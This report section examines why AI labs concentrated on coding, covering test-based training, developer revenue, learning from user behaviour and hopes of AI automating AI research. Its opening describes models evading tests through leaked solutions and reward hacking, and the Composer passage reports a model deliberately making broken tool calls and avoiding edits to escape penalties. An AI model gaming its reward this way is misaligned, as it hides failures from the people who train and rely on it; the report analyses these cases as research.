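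Hiding the tests until the attempt ends prevents the first trick and makes the second much harder. Leftover solutions are harder to rule out. A project's deleted code may survive in a compiled file, a cache or a copy that another program installed. Ye and colleagues remove these leftovers when they build an environment. They then have an agent search everything the model will be able to see, and they reject the task if a reviewer confirms that the agent found a way to avoid the work.

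Replacing tests with an AI judge would not solve the problem. Masud and colleagues list reward hacking as a recurring danger of learned rewards in particular, and DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for code for the same reason. SWE-RM and Behavioral Self-Rewarding limit the danger by ranking every pass above every failure, so a high score from the judge cannot make a failed repair count as a success. But that protection depends on the quality of the tests. A search for leaks finds only the tricks the searching agent can think of, and a more capable model in training may find others.

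## The case that developers paid most

Automatic tests help explain why labs could improve quickly at coding, but labs with limited computing power still had to decide that coding was worth the effort. The commercial explanation is that programmers and their employers were the labs' best-paying customers, so the labs built what those customers wanted.

Willison made this argument in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, after Anthropic and OpenAI released new models at higher API prices in April 2026 and took steps to hold business customers to those prices instead of offering steep discounts. Both companies were planning to go public, which gave them a reason to raise revenue quickly. But Willison suspected the more important reason was that they had finally found products people would pay full price for: Claude Code, Codex and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for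 office work.

### Why an agent costs more than a chat

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, but only 50 million, or 5.6%, were paying consumer subscribers, as Willison pointed out. Subscribers also pay the same monthly fee regardless of how much they use the chatbot. API customers pay for every token, and a coding agent uses many tokens because it keeps rereading the same text.

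The model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the whole history of the task again at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500. Over 30 steps the model reads:

**(30 × 10,000) + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 1,170,000 tokens**

The model writes only 15,000 tokens. In a task of 60 steps, it would read about 4.1 million tokens, three and a half times as many, because the later steps include more history.

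Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, the 30-step task costs $4.98. Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently read, and a 90% discount would cut the cost to about $1.01. A chat question with 500 tokens read and 500 written costs 1.2 cents, so the agent's task brings in about 400 times as much revenue without the discount and more than 80 times as much with it.

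Bills rose as programmers gave agents longer tasks. Rojas (2026) reported in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* that Claude Code cost large companies about $13 a day per developer, up from about $6 some months earlier.

The lab has to spend some of this extra revenue on computing power for the rereading. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

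### What a programmer's time is worth

Claude Code's daily bill of $13 is small compared with the cost of a programmer. Assuming that employing a programmer in the United States costs $150,000 a year, an hour of work costs about $75, so $13 pays for about ten minutes of the programmer's time.

Labour costs also affect how much more a better model is worth. Suppose one model completes 70% of its tasks and another completes 80%, and each failure takes up an hour of a programmer's time. The better model saves an average of $7.50 in labour per task, which is more than the token bill in the example above, so the weaker model would be more expensive overall even if its tokens were free.

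Buyers have mostly behaved as this reasoning predicts. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks its customers' spending on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra, the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, took 69.5% of spending in October 2026. Cheaper models were available. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, for example, cost a fifth as much per token as its Fable 5.1. Menlo Ventures likewise estimated that open-source models accounted for 19% of business use but only 4% of spending. Both companies' figures cover all uses of AI, so they are only indirect evidence about programmers.

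Anthropic's approach to discounts suggests it expected customers to keep paying. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, the company took a hard line once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, while OpenAI was more flexible.

Menlo Ventures estimated that new budgets funded 55% of the additional spending on AI and existing software or labour budgets funded the rest, so high wages do not mean that companies paid for agents by cutting jobs. But at the heaviest users, spending on AI can approach the wage bill. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites Anthropic's own report that in April 2026 its staff's use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic does not pay those prices, so the figure measures how much its staff used Claude, not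 what the company spent.

### How much businesses spent on coding

Menlo Ventures produced the broadest estimate by combining its poll with a model of the market. A poll of a few hundred people can show how buyers divide their budgets, but the dollar totals depend heavily on the market model.

| Category | Annual spending, September 2026 | Share of AI applications | Share of all business AI spending |
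|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' own coding agents, chiefly Claude Code and Codex | $24.0 billion | 31% | 14% |
| Other coding tools | $10 billion | 13% | 6% |
| All coding | $34.0 billion | 44% | 19% |
| Chatbots | $25.0 billion | 32% | 14% |
| All applications | $77.3 billion | 100% | 44% |
| All business AI spending | $176.8 billion | – | 100% |

Businesses spent more on coding than on any other AI application, but coding was less than a fifth of their total AI spending. That total also includes the API access that companies buy to build AI into their own products.

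A year earlier, the labs' own agents had brought in only about $1 billion. Other coding tools grew 2.9 times to $10 billion, so they must have started at about $3.4 billion. These figures imply that spending on coding rose between seven and eight times in a year, and that the labs' share of the coding market went from less than a quarter to about 70%. All business spending on AI rose 5.4 times over the same period. In 2025 a lab could earn money from coding mainly by supplying models for other companies' tools, but by late 2026 most of the money went to the labs' own products.

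Some of that money can appear in the totals twice. Suppose a company pays $100 to Cursor, an AI code editor, and Cursor pays $60 of it to Anthropic to use its models. Cursor records $100 of revenue and Anthropic records $60, although the customer spent only $100. In a market estimate, the $100 would count as spending on coding applications, and the $60 might count again as spending on API access.

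Any double counting makes little difference to coding's share. The independent tools took in about $10 billion. Even if they had passed all of it on to the labs, and Menlo Ventures had counted all of it twice, removing the duplicate would lower the overall total to $166.8 billion and raise coding's share from 19% to 20%. Coding's share may also be understated because some companies build their own coding agents on the API, and this spending may not be counted as coding. If the dollar totals are about right, 19% is more likely to be too low than too high.

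Menlo Ventures' stake in Anthropic is a stronger reason for caution. The firm published the report under a banner congratulating Anthropic "from your partners at Menlo Ventures" on its share offering.

Kharazian offers an independent check based on payments. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. This figure and the 44% in the table measure different things, because engineers buy API access to build products such as customer service chatbots as well as tools to write code. Ramp's customers also include an unusually large number of startups and technology companies, as SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) noted. Coding's share of AI spending across the whole economy is probably well below 72%. Still, programmers or their departments came first in both a poll by an Anthropic investor and payment records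 from an expense software company.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus that describes the company's business and finances before it sells shares to the public. Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier.

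Most of the money came from customers who pay by use. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports $13.06 billion from these customers and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year.

Those large customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September, according to Sacra. They spent an average of about $2.2 million. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, spending an average of about $230.

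None of these totals separates coding from other work. The closest to a direct comparison is for Claude Enterprise, a plan for large organisations. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month. 华尔街见闻 and SaaStr both reported that the top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or at most about $1,500. The summary at the top of the 华尔街见闻 article omits "top 5%", so the twentyfold gap appears to apply to every Claude Code user.

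The ordinary user probably spends much closer to $75 than to $1,500. At the $13 a day that Rojas reported, a developer who used Claude Code on 21 working days would cost about $270 a month, less than four times the cost of a user who did no coding. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different periods and groups of customers, but it suggests that the heaviest users account for much of the gap, probably because they run agents for long periods or run several at once.

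In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year, with over half coming from enterprises. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue was then $14 billion, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Valuation Analysis*, so Claude Code made up about 18% of it.

The share may have risen since, but to roughly 35% at most. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and Menlo Ventures estimated $24.0 billion for all the labs' coding agents, including Codex as well as Claude Code. The claim that Anthropic earned most of its money from coding therefore depends on counting coding tools that other companies run on its API. Programming made up a large part of API traffic in Anthropic's September 2025 study, but it is not clear how large a part it was a year later.

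### Dependence on a few customers

The strongest evidence that Anthropic relied on coding for revenue in 2025 came from reports that treated this as a weakness. VentureBeat reported that year that the company's revenue was tied to two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and warned that they might move to OpenAI's newly released GPT-5, which performed better than OpenAI's earlier models and cost less. Longterm Wiki puts the two customers' payments at about $1.2 billion, or more than 25% of Anthropic's revenue. If those figures are right, that share came from programmers before counting anyone who used Claude Code or paid Anthropic directly.

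By 2026 the company depended less on any one customer. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that none provided more than 10%. The top five's share also fell during the year. Sacra reports that other customers provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five. For the nine-month figure to reach 25%, the top five must have provided about 29% in the first half.

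Ramp's data suggest that AI spending is more concentrated than these percentages imply. Among the businesses Kharazian studied, 1% accounted for 80% of spending with OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them were technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. That 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, compared with $16.32 for the median business in the full sample. A financial shock to technology startups would therefore affect many of the labs' biggest customers at once.

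These customers can also leave quickly. Many pay by use and have made no commitment for future years, while Anthropic's contracts for computing power require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, as Fried noted. Cursor has already reduced its dependence on the labs by building its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investor note, warned that if business spending on coding levelled off or spread across specialised tools, Anthropic's revenue base would narrow before it had diversified.

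When customers pay by use and can switch models, a lab can easily lose them to a rival with a better model. This gives the lab a commercial reason to keep improving at coding even after it has succeeded.

### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

If labs chose coding for its revenue, slower growth there might push them elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by only 47% in the third. The percentage would have fallen even if Anthropic had added the same number of dollars each quarter, but it added $5.4 billion in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second.

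Spending slowed at about the same time among Ramp's heaviest-spending 1% of businesses. Their median monthly spending per employee peaked at $9,873 in July, fell by 13% in August and had only partly recovered by September. SaaStr attributed the slowdown mainly to lower prices. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the prospectus quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

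Price cuts explain part of the slowdown, but apparently less than half. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated the cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would bring the third-quarter increase to $6.0 billion, still about $800 million less than the second quarter's. The estimate may also overstate the effect, because lower prices encourage customers to use the models more.

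There are other plausible causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Some companies had also begun to resist their bills. In June, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reported a consultant's account of a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Such spending shows that agents can run up very large bills, but it is poor evidence of what the work was worth.

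By October the top 1% had passed their July peak, but engineering teams were using more AI and still spending less than they had in the summer. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens had fallen 21% in one month. So demand for coding was still growing, but the same amount of work brought in less money.

Other uses were also catching up. Customer success and support departments accounted for 13.3% of the spending Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Cowork was gaining users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. Both suggest that coding could lose its revenue lead in 2027 or later. They do less to explain why labs chose coding in 2025, when those alternatives hardly existed.

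### Chat was a large business too

Through 2025 OpenAI, which had the most popular chatbot, earned much more than Anthropic, the lab best known for coding. OpenAI's audited revenue for that year was $13.07 billion, a figure that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's was $4.59 billion. A lab copying the highest earner would therefore have built a better chatbot.

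Chat may still have brought in as much as coding in 2026. The $25.0 billion that Menlo Ventures estimated for chatbots covers only businesses. ChatGPT's 50 million consumer subscribers would add $12 billion a year if each paid $20 a month, bringing the total to $37 billion, slightly more than the estimate for coding. Many of those subscriptions also include some use of Codex, so chat and coding revenue can't be fully separated. On these estimates, coding led in business spending on applications, but not necessarily in all spending on AI.

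The case for coding rests more on what each additional user would pay:

| User | Approximate revenue per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user | $1.20 | OpenAI's total 2025 revenue divided by 900 million weekly users |
| Claude Enterprise user without Claude Code | Under $75 | Average for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Developer using Claude Code at a large company | $270 | $13 a day for 21 working days |
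| Top 5% of Claude Code users on Claude Enterprise | Up to $1,500 | 20 times the average for users without Claude Code |

The first figure is especially rough because it combines one year's revenue with the next year's users and includes OpenAI's revenue from businesses. But the figure for the developer in the third row is more than 200 times larger, and correcting the first could not close that gap.

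Anthropic earned a lot of revenue from a relatively small audience. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about two and a half times OpenAI's for all of 2025. Free chat was partly advertising for Anthropic, which recorded the computing cost of free access as a sales and marketing expense, according to 华尔街见闻.

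### Did the money come before the skill?

Revenue may be a result of the models' skill at coding rather than a reason for it. On this view, labs became good at coding because it was easy to train, and customers then bought what worked. Menlo Ventures offers some support for this, explaining that spending is concentrated in coding and chatbots because agents there have an environment to act in, workflows to learn and results they can verify. The tests that help a lab train a model also help a customer decide whether to trust its work.

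Anthropic earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, $3.4 billion in the second half and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Nearly all its coding revenue therefore came well after Claude 3.5 Sonnet established its reputation with programmers in 2024. That revenue could not have funded the model, although Anthropic may have expected to earn it.

Revenue also seems to follow capability in the short term. If Mowshowitz is right about the third quarter, Anthropic lost ground commercially when its models fell behind. Sacra describes customers who use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new release changes which model is best at a task.

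Programmers brought in more money per user because their work was expensive, took many tokens and was done for employers who could pay by use. A model's skill alone does not bring in that much. ChatGPT was good enough at everyday questions to attract 900 million people a week, but about 94% of them did not pay for a consumer subscription.

Revenue then gave the labs a reason to focus further on the customers who provided it. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it organised its research priorities, product plans and sales teams around business use, according to 华尔街见闻. This is the most direct evidence in these accounts that paying customers influenced what a lab worked on, but it dates from 2026, covers businesses in general, and comes from a company describing itself to investors. The commercial explanation therefore accounts much better for why labs put more and more into coding from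 2025 onward than for how Anthropic first took the lead.

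## The case that fast adoption fed back into the models

Developers gave the labs information as well as money. According to the third explanation, they tried new models sooner than other customers did and left a clearer record of whether the output was good. A lab that attracted them early could learn faster than its rivals, build a better coding model and attract more developers.

Adoption could give a lab useful information in three ways. Developers who switch between models show the lab how its models compare with its rivals'. When developers keep, edit or delete code that a model wrote, they produce data that can train the next version. A lab's own engineers can also find faults in a tool by using it in their daily work before customers see it. Each of these needs separate evidence, because a lab could learn a great deal about its market without training a model on any user data.

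### Switching models from a menu

In Cursor, as in GitHub Copilot, programmers can change from one lab's model to another's in seconds, and change back just as easily.

Developers' opinions could therefore change quickly. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many developers felt it had taken the lead in coding, according to TechTalks' *Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes reshuffles the AI coding leaderboard with token efficiency*. The article suggested that Anthropic might have regained the lead less than two months later with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noted that rival models were only "a dropdown list away". This is one writer's impression, but it fits the short gaps between releases.

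Cursor learns more from developers' choices in its model menu than the labs do, because it can see when a developer switches from one model to another. Anthropic and OpenAI see only whether calls to their own models have risen or fallen. A lab with its own coding agent can observe whole sessions, but it can't directly compare its models with rivals' models there.

Whether an editor offers a lab's models also depends on who owns the editor. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed a cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It let the deadline pass without cutting off access, and on 2 December it agreed to keep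 supplying the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the new agreement put stronger protections around the use of the output of OpenAI's models. For three months OpenAI was prepared to give up its place in a popular editor, and what it could learn there, because a competitor owned the editor.

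Developers seem to switch agents less readily than they switch models in a menu. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, cites reporting by The Information that many engineers did not want to leave Claude Code even as it became more expensive. At more than 200 companies tracked by the firm Weave, the cost per Claude Code user more than doubled in the first half of 2026, yet the number of active users tripled.

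Business spending also shifted, though more slowly than opinion. Menlo Ventures estimated that in one year Google's share of company spending on model APIs fell from 21% to 9%, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%. These figures cover all uses of the API, not just coding. They suggest that a lab can lose a strong position within a year, even if few customers leave in the week a rival releases a better model.

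### What the adoption figures count

In August 2026 OpenAI's head of Codex confirmed that the product had passed 20 million weekly users, but the number of programmers using it was probably well below that. According to internal data obtained by CNBC, the 20 million covered OpenAI's coding and work agents together. OpenAI's July count of 10 million also combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. In June OpenAI counted 5 million users of Codex alone, about a fifth of whom were analysts, marketers and other non-developers.

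Growth figures for coding tools are easy to mislabel. The summary at the top of the Huxiu article reports four-week user growth of 20.8% for Codex and 5.2% for Claude Code. According to the main text, both figures are a data firm's estimates of revenue growth, and the Codex estimate assumes the product brings in 45% of OpenAI's business revenue.

By September 2026, agents accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, or 130.9 trillion tokens a week, according to Menlo Ventures. Agent traffic had grown 37-fold since overtaking human traffic in February, while human traffic had grown fivefold. But agents use so many more tokens than chats do that a small number of developers could produce most of the traffic.

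The most striking figure comes from public GitHub projects, where some agents label their work. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 225.8 million labelled items by the end of November and attributed 83% of them to Claude Code. Most of those items were commits, which are saved sets of changes, and a single pull request can contain dozens. Codex does not sign its commits, so Amplifying counted its pull requests instead. Counting pull requests for every tool produces a very different ranking:

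| Tool | Labelled commits | Pull requests opened by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Does not sign commits | 5.1 million |
| Claude Code | 188.2 million | 4.2 million |
| GitHub Copilot | 4.3 million | 1.9 million |
| Jules (Google) | 1.3 million | 1.2 million |
| Cursor | 15.2 million | 0.6 million |

By this measure Claude Code's share falls from 83% to about 32%, behind Codex. The 32% figure is probably too low, because Amplifying finds these pull requests by matching text in their descriptions. Its separate weekly series shows 1.9 million pull requests with a Claude Code label in one week of November, nearly half the supposed all-time total.

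In the weekly series, Codex led Claude Code by 82,000 pull requests to 7,700 in September 2025, and Claude Code led by 1.9 million to 286,000 in November 2026. Such a large reversal is unlikely to be entirely an error, but the series has obvious faults. It shows Jules falling to nine pull requests a week and Copilot's agent to 170, each a drop of about 99% or more in four weeks. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real, but a broken tracking signal seems more likely because Copilot has 4.7 million paying users. The series also omits work in private projects and most of what developers do with Codex on their own computers.

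All these counts point to very rapid adoption, which the explanation requires. They do not show that adoption improved the models.

### How Cursor Tab learned from its users

Cursor has published the most detailed accounts of how a company trains on developers' behaviour. One describes Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day across all users. Cursor records whether the programmer accepts each suggestion.

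Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wanted to reduce unhelpful suggestions, which interrupt people as they work. Their simplified example gives an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated and accounted for the suggestion's length.

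GitHub Copilot had earlier handled the same problem with a separate filter. According to an outside analysis from 2022, the filter calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model to withhold suggestions, so the decision could use what the model had learned about code.

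The training works much like the reinforcement learning described earlier, but uses programmers' decisions instead of test results. The data has to come from the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version's suggestions do not show how people would respond to the current ones. Cursor therefore repeatedly released a model, collected reactions to it and used them to train the next version. Each cycle took an hour and a half to two hours.

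The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if programmers had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. The main benefit was fewer interruptions, and the results do not show that Tab wrote better code.

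Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally designed Copilot to get as many suggestions accepted as possible, but found that this could favour many short, simple ones. GitHub then also began counting how many of the accepted characters programmers kept, and its next model scored 20% higher on that measure.

### From single edits to a coding agent

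In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its model for coding agents. An agent's work is harder to score than a single suggestion, because a session may include many edits, commands and messages. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of the model.
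2. Its software converts what users did into rewards.
3. Engineers use the rewards to update the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that it has not become noticeably worse.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again.

Different groups of users received different versions of Composer 1.5. After the live training, edits survived in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These results are the best published evidence that developers' behaviour can improve a coding agent. The quality gains were modest, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day might accumulate many of them.

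Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. At first Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, so Composer learned to make broken requests on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

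Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to cheat, because they notice when the work is not done. That is true of obvious failures, but Composer typically received feedback within an hour, so a security flaw that nobody found for a month would have counted as a success. Tests written in advance can catch some problems that a satisfied user misses.

Live feedback was also a relatively late addition to Composer's training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages, in which Cursor first trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on a large amount of code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Most of the training thus resembled the automatic checking described earlier in this report, and user behaviour mainly showed how people react, which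 simulations handle badly.

Usage can also improve models without becoming training data. Cursor chose the mix of simulated tasks for Composer 2 to match what its users most often asked for. A lab that knows developers spend much of their time debugging can build more debugging tasks without copying anyone's code.

### Whose code the companies may use

A system like Cursor's requires permission to train on users' sessions, and most business customers do not give it. Until late August 2025, Anthropic did not train on individual subscribers' Claude Code sessions by default either. Its *Data usage* page for Claude Code ruled out training on prompts, code or even feedback unless the customer had opted in.

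On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether the company could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October to decide. Anthropic would keep their data for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they refused. The new terms did not apply to business plans or the API.

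By late 2026 the terms were broadly as follows:

| Company | Individual users | Business and API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May train on chats and Claude Code sessions if the user's setting is on | No training unless the customer opts in; may use feedback that customers submit |
| OpenAI | May train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out; Codex has a separate setting for full working environments | No training by default, including on Codex in ChatGPT Business |
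| Cursor | May train on code, prompts and editor actions if "Privacy Mode" is off | Same setting |

Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme in which organisations can let the company train on their Claude Code sessions. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may also pass prompts to the lab whose model the user has selected if Privacy Mode is off and the account was created on or after 15 October 2025.

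These terms weaken the link between revenue and training data. Large customers provided about three quarters of Anthropic's revenue, and by default Anthropic cannot train on their work. An individual on a monthly subscription may supply more usable training data than a company spending millions.

Many companies have good reason to keep it that way, since their code may be confidential. In October 2026 The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported an internal inquiry into a possible breach of confidentiality. The inquiry does not establish that any data was misused, but customers who worry about misuse are less likely to opt in.

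Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before Claude Code, so Claude Code sessions cannot have helped train it. They are also unlikely to have contributed much to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on the same day as Claude Code's first preview. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out a month after the change in terms. TechTalks lists user-provided data among that model's training material, but some of the data may have come from people who had already opted in. If large-scale training on Claude Code sessions made a difference, it was probably to the models of late 2025 and 2026, by which time Anthropic already had its reputation for coding.

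### Engineers testing their own tools

Staff use avoids most of these restrictions, because a company can study its own engineers' sessions without using customers' data. It also favours coding over most other professional work. An AI lab employs many programmers but few accountants or nurses, so it can quickly learn from its own staff whether a coding agent is annoying to use, while it would need to arrange a trial to learn the same about hospital software.

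Anthropic built Claude Code partly for its own staff, but Cursor has explained more clearly how it turned such use into a benchmark. TechTalks' *Why Cursor’s custom coding LLM challenges AI giants* (2025) says the company built its benchmark, CursorBench, from requests its own engineers had made to agents. The solutions changed a median of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and a related benchmark, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The requests were also much shorter, with a median of 390 characters against 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, so the agent had to make larger changes with less explanation.

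In one task, an engineer complained that a job had reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent received the code and the live system's logs, which included unrelated warnings. The cause was a bug in another program that converted the code before it ran. The converted code kept the error from the first attempt and raised it again after later attempts had succeeded. Programmers regularly deal with this sort of confusion, but few public benchmarks include it.

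Cursor's engineers revise the benchmark as their own work changes. By the third version, the typical task involved more than twice as many files and lines of code as in the first. This keeps the test difficult, but the benchmark is based on the code of one company, whose engineers know their own tools unusually well and whose projects may not resemble a bank's or a hospital's. The code can also leak into training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which presented a model the company had trained with SpaceX's AI unit, left out the CursorBench score because an earlier copy of Cursor's code had accidentally ended up in the model's training data.

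### Did user data improve a frontier model?

Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, is the most informative case so far. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that recorded how developers and agents worked with code and tools. If such data were enough to put a lab ahead, Grok 4.5 should have been among the best coding models available.

The model was competitive but did not lead. SpaceX's AI unit published results in which its model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks at less than half the price per token. But the company did not claim that it beat the largest, latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August Musk told Cursor's staff that the unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

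The data may still have helped. SpaceX may have started further behind, and Grok 4.5 might have been considerably worse without it. Cursor gave no comparison with a version trained without the data, and the release also used new reinforcement learning tasks and a broader mix of material from science and office work. Comparing two frontier models that differ only in whether they were trained on users' coding sessions would settle the question, but no lab has published such a comparison.

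The evidence that fast adoption helped labs learn about the market is much stronger than the evidence that it improved training. Developers could compare rival models on their own work within days of a release, and companies could see how usage changed. Cursor has shown that training on live user behaviour can make suggestions less intrusive and an agent slightly more useful, but both results concern specialised models. A lab that learned from the market that it was falling behind still had to find a way to improve its model, and its rivals could often learn the same thing just as quickly.

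## The case that labs wanted AI to do AI research

Engineers at Anthropic and Cursor used their own daily work to improve their coding tools. According to the fourth explanation, the labs also hoped these tools would become good enough to speed up the building of AI and eventually take over much of it. AI researchers write code to prepare training data, run experiments and analyse the results, so a model that codes well can help build the next one. Other skills, such as drafting contracts, may earn money but help little with this work.

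Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*, a newsletter article from June 2026, suggests that revenue may not be the labs' main motive, and that they believe coding agents could become good enough to improve the code behind the models. The article doesn't quote anyone who works at a lab to support this.

Part of the attraction is that the gains could compound. Suppose a new model lets a lab build the next one in ten months instead of twelve. If that next model is better at research, the one after it might take eight. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term in two ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement. Others use it for any substantial help that AI gives in building its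 successor, and AI was already giving that kind of help by 2026.

Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up computer systems and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results and choosing what to try next). Coding skill covers most of the engineering and the practical side of the research. They also argue that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, a model could contribute a great deal without having original ideas.

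### What the labs said, and when

The earliest and vaguest statement that people cite for this aim comes from a document Anthropic prepared for investors. TechCrunch reported on it in April 2023, more than a year before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. The company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic wrote that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

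The passages TechCrunch quoted do not give automated AI research as the reason that nobody could close the lead. Such a lead suggests that progress would compound, but a lab could also stay ahead by earning more and spending the money on larger training runs.

OpenAI was much more explicit. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal targets: an automated research assistant, which he called an "intern", running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might completely fail to meet them. That December OpenAI published a post about recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it.

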